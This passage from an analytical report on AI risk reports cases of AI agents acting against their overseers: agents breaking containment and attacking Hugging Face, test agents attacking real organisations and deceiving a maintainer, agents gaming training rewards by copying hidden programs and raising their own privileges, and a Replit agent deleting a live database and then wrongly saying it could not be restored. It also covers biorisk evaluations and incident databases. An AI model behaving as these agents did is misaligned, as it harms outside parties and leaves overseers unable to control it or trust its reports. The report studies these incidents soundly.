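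The independent account also has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the range of dates they examined and could remove non-public information from the report. They could not run the research model. Because the records were so long, the investigators left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages come from logs and are fairly reliable, but the findings about motives are less so. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for that.

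### Other tests and an ordinary deployment

Other organisations' tests went wrong in similar ways. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests going back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It ran agents on a cyber security challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes.

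In one case, an agent tried to get a software maintainer to accept code, which the maintainer rejected. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. Monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

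The institute had disabled some of the models' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the institute also had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. These agents therefore broke fewer explicit rules than those at OpenAI, although no one had asked them to deceive anybody.

Agents have also done damage in ordinary use. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had repeatedly told it to change nothing, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Lemkin noticed the loss himself and recovered the records. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

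*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent failures and weaknesses from 2022 to early September 2026. In 92 of them, something went wrong without any attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. Tests of agents can miss this kind of failure. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely cited test, involve an attacker trying to trick the agent.

In the registry's records of attacks and accidents outside research, generative systems did harm almost as often when they were simple assistants as when they were fully autonomous. Harm occurred in 6 of the 7 records involving assistants and 30 of the 33 involving fully autonomous systems. When research reports are included, the shares involving real harm are 8 per cent for assistants and 54 per cent for fully autonomous systems, largely because most of the assistant records describe weaknesses that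 researchers reported before anyone was harmed.

The registry also can't show how often agents fail, because it doesn't count successful runs. It leaves out narrow programs that make eligibility or ranking decisions, so readers can't use it to compare those programs with general systems. One person assigned or settled the original labels. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells security products for agents.

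### Two explanations

On the first reading, capable systems pursued a goal against their instructions, and systems will do this more effectively as they improve. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". Soon after the attack, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts that METR's team later read are evidence against Fortune's suggestion. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another called the activity malicious and stayed out, but such refusals were very rare. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours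 before the attack joined in.

The second reading is that people built and supervised these systems badly. Breakthrough Journal, a magazine that generally favours new technology, made this case, arguing that training had rewarded undetected cheating and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment, with the usual safeguards off. The two writers say they have no special expertise in AI, but OpenAI's own report supports much of their account.

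OpenAI gives examples of training tasks that rewarded the wrong behaviour. One asked an agent to recreate a program that it could test but not see. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received full credit. Another asked an agent to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gave itself extra privileges on the machine, changed the time and was again rewarded. A system that learns from rewards becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them, and OpenAI found that such behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind the research model.

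Neither reading accounts for all the facts equally well.

| Fact | Capable systems pursuing a goal | Poor engineering |
|---|---|---|
| 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones that no model had ever solved | Badly: agents with solvable tasks were just as capable | Well: solvable tasks would have removed much of the pressure to cheat |
| In OpenAI's later tests, the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold with the prompt and software used in ChatGPT | Badly: the model's underlying ability was the same | Well: ordinary controls made most of the difference |
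| Agents' reasoning acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits, and they carried on | Well | Partly: rewards explain the habit, but the instructions were clear |
| Agents found unknown software flaws and combined them into a deep break-in | Well | Badly: weak containment provides an opening but not the skill to use it |
| Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how to cheat | Badly: this did nothing for their own task | Partly: OpenAI had trained its models to work together |
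| Replit's agent deleted a live database in ordinary use | Partly: it ignored an instruction, but deleting data takes little skill | Well: it had access that it did not need |

The claim that danger grows with ability is hard to test. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks and more room to reason. But 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model, which was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its training in persistence may have mattered more than its general ability. The published reports don't include the number of agents OpenAI launched with each model, so outsiders can't calculate how often each model's agents joined.

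Breakthrough Journal goes too far in the other direction when it says that every high-profile incident involved models in training, in settings designed to test their limits. GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released to the public. The agent that tried to get online on 8 May was supposed to be filling in a spreadsheet, and Lemkin was a paying customer. The magazine also calls misalignment incoherent, because people apply the term both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys a rule against cheating. Calling the first misuse and the second misalignment removes most of that difficulty.

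Both readings of July 2026 can be true. They differ mainly over whether known safeguards will still be enough for more capable systems. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is large, but it comes from preliminary experiments on its own products, and companies run agents in huge numbers. If 1 run in 10 would lead to a break-in without safeguards (an invented figure) and safeguards cut this to 1 in 1,000, a company that launches 50,000 runs should still expect 50 break-ins.

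A better test would change a model's training without changing its ability. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for outside investigators to be able to run such experiments. They would remove part of a model's training data, retrain it and see whether the behaviour persists. If a model that had never been rewarded for cheating stayed within its limits, even on impossible tasks, that would be strong evidence for the engineering explanation. If it broke out anyway, better rewards would not be enough to prevent this.

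### What generality added

A system does not need to be general to cheat or escape. The racing program and Bird and Layzell's algorithm were narrow, and both exploited faulty objectives. The Morris worm was also narrow, and it spread where nobody wanted it.

But suppose OpenAI had given the same impossible tasks, faulty rewards and weak containment to a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by feeding other software huge numbers of varied inputs. The fuzzer would have kept trying inputs until its time ran out, and it might have crashed its target or overloaded a server. It could not have read a research paper about the test, searched the internet for keys, written new attack code for another company's servers or divided the work among hundreds of copies.

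The agents chose Hugging Face as a target and wrote the attack themselves. A worm could have done as much damage, but a person would have had to choose the target and write the attack first. Poor engineering explains why the agents cheated and how they got out, while their general ability explains how far they got afterwards. The same mistake by a company's engineers therefore becomes more harmful as the systems they test improve.

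Generality mattered less in the deletion of Lemkin's database. A faulty script of a few lines could have deleted it, and denying access to live data would have stopped either the script or the agent. The agent's generality did affect how Lemkin tried to control it. Because it could follow written requests, he relied on one as his safeguard, which he would not have done with an ordinary script.

### Pauses and new controls

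OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used the same family of research models, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model behind the attack. In its report, OpenAI also promised tighter limits on what agents can reach and automated monitoring of their reasoning wherever they have tools. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. Under that rule, they would probably have paused the ExploitGym run that they allowed to continue in June.

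On 18 August, the company announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI itself stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The agent did far less than those in July, but it got out after two months of work on containment, which is evidence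 against the view that a few obvious repairs would be enough after the July attack.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits staff had set. OpenAI said it would resume the paused training only when it was confident additional safeguards were in place.

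## Biological misuse: specialised tools and general models

Biological misuse would start with a person who wants to do harm, whereas nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert would not need AGI to develop a new biological weapon, only a model with strong biological abilities. Such a model would be working as built, so the tests and limits that would have saved Knight Capital would not help much, and making the model more accurate would increase the danger.

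The argument shows that a system can be dangerous without being general, but whether narrow systems pose the larger biological risk depends on how much each kind adds to what people can already do.

### What each kind of system could add

Biological design tools are narrow AI systems trained on data about genes, proteins or other molecules. They predict how a molecule will behave or propose new molecules with a chosen property. The best known, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins. The same kind of prediction could help someone design a medicine or a weapon. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) calls these tools "a different threat surface to LLMs" (large language models).

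In 2023, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that language models might let more people do what experts can already do, while design tools might increase the harm an expert could cause. Suppose that 10,000 people have the skill to carry out an attack and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, which gives an average of one attempt a century. A language model that raised the number of skilled people to 100,000 would make that one attempt a decade. A design tool that made each attack ten times as deadly would increase the expected harm by the same factor without adding any attempts, and the two together would increase it a hundredfold.

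In practice the two roles overlap. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, focuses on agents that use biological design tools. An agent that can run such a tool might let a less skilled person do some of what an expert can. General-purpose models can also help experts directly. In such cases AI amplifies existing expertise, says Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. The experts cited in the article consider organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff the more immediate risk.

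### The specialised tools and their safeguards

In six hours, a drug-discovery model can list 40,000 molecules predicted to be toxic if someone reverses its purpose, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). Somebody would still have to make the molecules and test whether the predictions were right.

In August, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that generative AI had helped to compose a complete working genome for the first time. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infect bacteria, according to *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times. The article adds that a fairly small model can do such work if it has good biological data. Laws that identify dangerous models by their training compute could therefore miss such a model.

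In the most systematic assessment, RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading biological tools for their potential misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 were "Amber", meaning that they needed a closer look case by case. The other 29 were in neither group. The index rates what a tool could contribute to an attack, not how likely anyone is to use it. It covers only the most advanced tools, so the proportions don't apply to biological software in general.

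The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, noted that 8 of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. It also cited a survey in which only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. The company behind a chatbot can refuse a request, keep a record of it and ban the user. None of that is possible when people download a biological tool or an open general-purpose model and run it on their own computers.

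RAND acknowledges that most assessments so far cover only a single point in time, and describes oversight as fragmented across countries and institutions. It is building a public observatory that will rate new tools as they appear. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiered access, in which developers check who users are before giving them the riskier tools. Tiered access would help only with tools that are not already public.

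### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

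The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks.

| | Language model and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task, part of that sequence | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

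The main result therefore depends on nine people. One more success in the language-model group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a three-quarters reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

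If the models had doubled the odds of success, about 9 or 10 people in their group would have finished. With so few successes overall, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the interval includes the possibility of no benefit. But a modest benefit is the most likely reading, because people with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.

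The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 increased a typical novice's chances several-fold. It can't rule out a doubling, which would matter if many people tried. The work was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and never asked participants to combine the steps into a whole project. But it was harder in others, because participants could not ask another person for help or continue after eight weeks.

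The models helped much more with biology problems solved on a computer. In another study published in February 2026, by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and co-authors, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on such problems as those with only the internet. Developers rely heavily on tests of this sort. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically marked questions made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

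One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from a text. Consistent with this, both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. It also reports that 2026 models give better advice. The trial is therefore a weaker guide to current models, although better advice may not lead to better laboratory work, and no comparable published trial has tested novices with the newer models.

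### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers have their own evidence on newer models. Anthropic, which has published some of the most detailed, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it.
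- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop and use such a weapon without one of the world's few leading specialists.

Anthropic first applied stronger protections in 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, likewise treats that model as having CB-1 abilities while conceding that it is hard to be sure.

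The company judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in language models and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an invented disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all the specialist pairs, but that result would occur by chance one time in five if all six pairs were equally good. Independent graders estimated that such plans would normally take 40 to 95 working days. However, every pair used the model, so the exercise could not measure what the model added.

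The evidence against CB-2 is that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that experts considered new, and sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. In a separate exercise, five teams used it to plan catastrophic attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic did not test any of the designs in a laboratory, so the evidence both for and against CB-2 rests mainly on experts' assessments of written work.

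The CB-2 threshold has changed. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop new weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. But the company also says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so under the old wording it would have been much harder to conclude that the model fell below the threshold.

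Anthropic hired external experts to test Mythos 5 but made the CB-2 judgment itself, and no outside body has confirmed it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent review of the public evidence on the next version, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. However, it calls Anthropic's failure to ask third parties to check the claim "highly concerning" and notes that some of the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so by August, according to The Next Web.

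Anthropic's safeguards have failed too. The company relies on filters that block dangerous requests to keep the public version of Mythos 5 from helping with weapons. In its August risk report, it disclosed that such filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they had about 133 million exchanges with the models. A later search found no clearly concerning misuse, although another Claude model did most of that work. Misuse may not require a badly designed model, but in this case poor supervision had removed the main protection against it.

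### Skill and materials as obstacles

Sceptics say that information has never been the hardest part of making a biological weapon. In Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, the Australian security researcher Brendan Walker-Munro distinguishes between having the instructions and being able to carry them out, and experts estimate that the necessary equipment and materials cost tens of thousands of dollars. The sceptics' view has some historical support, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s and still failed in its attempts at biological attacks. Many scientists also consider existing controls adequate, according to MIT Technology Review.

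Known cases of misuse are inconclusive. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers outside the United States had used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons, and it banned their accounts. But legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Indian police investigated an alleged plot in which the suspects had asked chatbots about a toxin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

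Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, a biosecurity group. The trial's researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. But the later tasks proved much harder than expected, with or without AI. The cost of materials is a weak defence against a well-funded organisation, and laboratory automation may reduce the need for manual skill.

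If materials remain an obstacle to attackers, governments can make them harder to get without settling whether general or narrow AI is more dangerous. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025) found practical measures against AI-enabled biological threats "underdeveloped". A RAND report of August 2026 proposed nine measures, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). They include protecting biological tools and datasets, disrupting access to materials and preparing health services well enough to deter an attack. By November the United States had imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts gave the rules tempered praise, according to an article in *Science* listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Recent stories*.

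## What incident counts and forecasts can say

Too few known biological plots have involved AI for anyone to estimate the risk from them. Researchers have collected thousands of public records of other AI failures in databases. The totals depend heavily on how each database finds and sorts its events, which limits what they can show about whether narrow or general systems do more harm. The records also contain almost no information about catastrophes, so people use forecasts for those.

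### How events get into the databases

Contributors to the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, send in news articles, legal filings and social media posts. Human editors decide whether each one describes harm or near harm involving AI, and they group all reports of one event into a single incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Of these, 84 per cent came from 123 named contributors, so a small group of people largely determines what gets in.

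The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label incidents in the AI Incident Database and adds none of its own. According to a description on the database's website, the model processes each incident twice, first to summarise and classify it and then to rate its severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* gives the severity scale as 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

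The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents (which did harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated events. The models then label each article, and the event takes the most common label, so an event with three articles becomes a hazard if two of them describe only a hazard. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit over a death two years earlier may appear as a new incident.

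*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) gives the tracker's total for March 2026, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives a newer one. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged both main databases with a third, AIAAIC, and removed duplicates and events that had caused no harm.

| Collection | Date | Total | Source |
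|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, through the MIT tracker | March 2026 | 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports | Krawczyk and colleagues |
| AI Incident Database | Mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | Mengesha and colleagues |
| AI Incident Database, through the MIT tracker | November 2026 | 1,600 incidents | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
| OECD monitor | Mid-2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Mengesha and colleagues |
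| Three databases merged | January 2016 to 6 September 2026 | 9,001 separate incidents | Allmendinger and colleagues |

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### Why there is no sound split between narrow and general

None of these totals reliably separates narrow systems from general-purpose models. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The MIT tracker labels every incident by cause, intent, timing, purpose and type of harm, but not by whether the system was general-purpose.

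The closest label to "general" or "narrow" in the incident data is a system's purpose, which is a different distinction. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. A program that only clones voices is narrow, but a general-purpose chatbot may also produce fake pictures, and news reports about scams often omit which product the criminal used. A bank's customer-service bot built on a general-purpose model could be classed as either general or narrow.

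In two other collections, the share of general systems mostly reflects what the researchers chose to collect. The agent registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues excludes narrow classifiers. Lambros and Wilson gathered 6,639 labelled incidents for *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, a study of language model security, and 95 per cent of them came from public lists of software vulnerabilities.

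In the tracker, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share that people caused intentionally rose. This may mean that misuse is overtaking design failure, but the number of design failures could still have grown. For example, if they went from 40 of 100 incidents in one year to 90 of 360 in a later year, their share would fall from 40 to 25 per cent while their number more than doubled.

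### Biases in the counts

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps an event must pass to enter an incident database, and point out that the losses compound. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge that it fits their definition. If a dramatic kind of harm has a 90 per cent chance of passing each step, 53 per cent of cases reach the database, compared with fewer than 2 per cent for a quiet kind with a 50 per cent chance. Two equally common harms would then differ 34-fold in the count.

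A shocking answer from an American chatbot easily passes these filters, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't, because no victim can see the pattern and no journalist reports it. Similarly, in records of harm to children, alarming events such as sexual deepfakes are more likely to surface than slowly growing dependence on a chatbot, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026). News counts therefore probably understate harm from narrow systems that make routine decisions about loans and benefits, but they also understate some harm from general systems.

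OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention while others fade. These shifts in coverage need not match changes in harm.

Company filings also largely omit slow, widely shared harms, because investors care about failures that cost the company money. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had to file with the SEC. The companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to such things as public information and democratic processes.

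Incident counts also don't measure how much people use a system. Mengesha and colleagues show how much this matters by estimating how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, American users who raised suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
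| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

The incident count rose sixfold, but on these estimates total harm rose much less, and harm per conversation fell. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own products to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59 per cent probability to their conclusion that harm per conversation fell while use grew.

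Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records to check the data drawn from news reports. Incidents entered the news-based data after an average delay of 170 days, so the most recent months look safer than they were. Abraham and colleagues recommend that expert panels weigh such counts alongside other evidence, as health officials do with incomplete data on a disease.

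A raw count gives every incident the same weight. The twelve chatbot entries for 2025 include individual suicides, safety tests, and summaries that might cover more than 100,000 conversations. Robodebt, with 433,000 victims, could count as one incident, the same as a single rude reply from a chatbot. Severity ratings help, but the numbers on the MIT scale are ranks, so adding them would wrongly treat five negligible incidents as equal to one catastrophic incident.

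### Three false missile warnings

Some of the most dangerous computer failures on record killed nobody. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both used computers to process signs of a missile attack, and three false warnings became well known:

- **9 November 1979.** Screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack. A test scenario had got into the live system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.
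- **3 June 1980.** Displays at American command posts showed changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the form of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip worth 46 cents had put twos in place of some zeros. It happened again three days later.
- **26 September 1983.** A new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar later confirmed that nothing was coming.

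The AI Incident Database includes near misses and counts the 1983 alarm as one incident. Official definitions are often stricter. The EU's definition of a serious incident, for example, requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues find that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely.

Brookings argued that even a dire failure of a narrow system would stay within one domain. The false warnings are strong evidence that this argument can't rule out a global catastrophe. The Soviet system had a single task, but people had connected its output to decisions about thousands of nuclear warheads. The damage a system can do depends on what people connect it to, as well as on the range of its abilities.

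These computers could not launch anything, and people would still have had to decide to use the weapons. In that respect the warnings were like the failed alarm in Ohio, which only informed its operators. Someone who thinks that only general AI could cause a global catastrophe can fairly point this out, but their claim then becomes the much weaker one that only general AI could cause a catastrophe without human weapons or human mistakes. That claim gives no reason to neglect a narrow system that makes nuclear war more likely.

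The three cases are weaker evidence about AI in particular. A test scenario caused the first alarm, and broken hardware caused the second. Only the Soviet software misclassified its sensor data, which is the kind of error a modern image classifier makes.

The three alarms can't show how likely a war was. If each had a 1-in-10 chance of starting one, there would still be a 73 per cent chance of getting through all three. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance, that would rise to 99.7 per cent. The peaceful outcome is consistent with both, and historians still disagree about how close the world came to war. Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation.

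### Forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030

There has been no AI catastrophe to count, so researchers ask people to estimate how likely one is. The best-known forecasts with a near-term deadline come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, exchanged arguments and could revise their answers. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median forecasts for AI were as follows.

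| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by the end of 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Extinction by the end of 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups' estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2030 differ by a factor of 35, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. The questions covered all kinds of AI, so even the higher estimate is not a forecast about general systems alone. Both groups answered before ChatGPT was released.

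In 2023 the Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. After eight weeks the worried group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent. Of the questions that could be settled before 2030, the one most likely to bring their views closer was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average. Much of the dispute was about speed, because the sceptics also thought a very bad outcome from AI fairly likely over the next thousand years, at 30 per cent compared with the worried group's 40.

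By mid-2025 enough of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved for the Institute to check the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. AI met that standard in July 2025. Across four questions on AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9 per cent, and the experts 25 per cent.

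This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01 per cent, which may rest on an expectation of slower progress. It is not good evidence for the experts' 0.35 per cent, because a model's ability to win a mathematics medal does not show that it would kill people. Participants who did better on the early questions also did not differ systematically in their views about catastrophe.

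In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was 5 per cent. The question had no deadline, so the answer can't be converted into an estimate of the risk by 2030.

A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute is more useful for the next few years. The institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but further testing suggested that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. The later trial with 153 novices gives some reason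 to think that the increase the experts estimated was too large.

### The break-even probability

These forecasts become easier to compare with present harm if one works out how likely a catastrophe would have to be to outweigh it. If the only harm counted is deaths, the two are equal when

*p* = (yearly deaths × years) ÷ deaths in the catastrophe

Here *p* is the probability that general systems cause the catastrophe during those years. Assume that narrow systems kill 10,000 people a year for five years, and that the catastrophe would kill 800 million, about a tenth of humanity:

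*p* = (10,000 × 5) ÷ 800,000,000 = 0.00625%, or 1 in 16,000

All three inputs are assumptions. The 10,000 figure is the weakest, because no database supports any estimate of deaths caused by narrow systems. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Break-even probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00625% | 1 in 16,000 |
| Narrow systems kill 1,000 a year | 0.000625% | 1 in 160,000 |
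| Narrow systems kill 100,000 a year | 0.0625% | 1 in 1,600 |
| The period is one year | 0.00125% | 1 in 80,000 |
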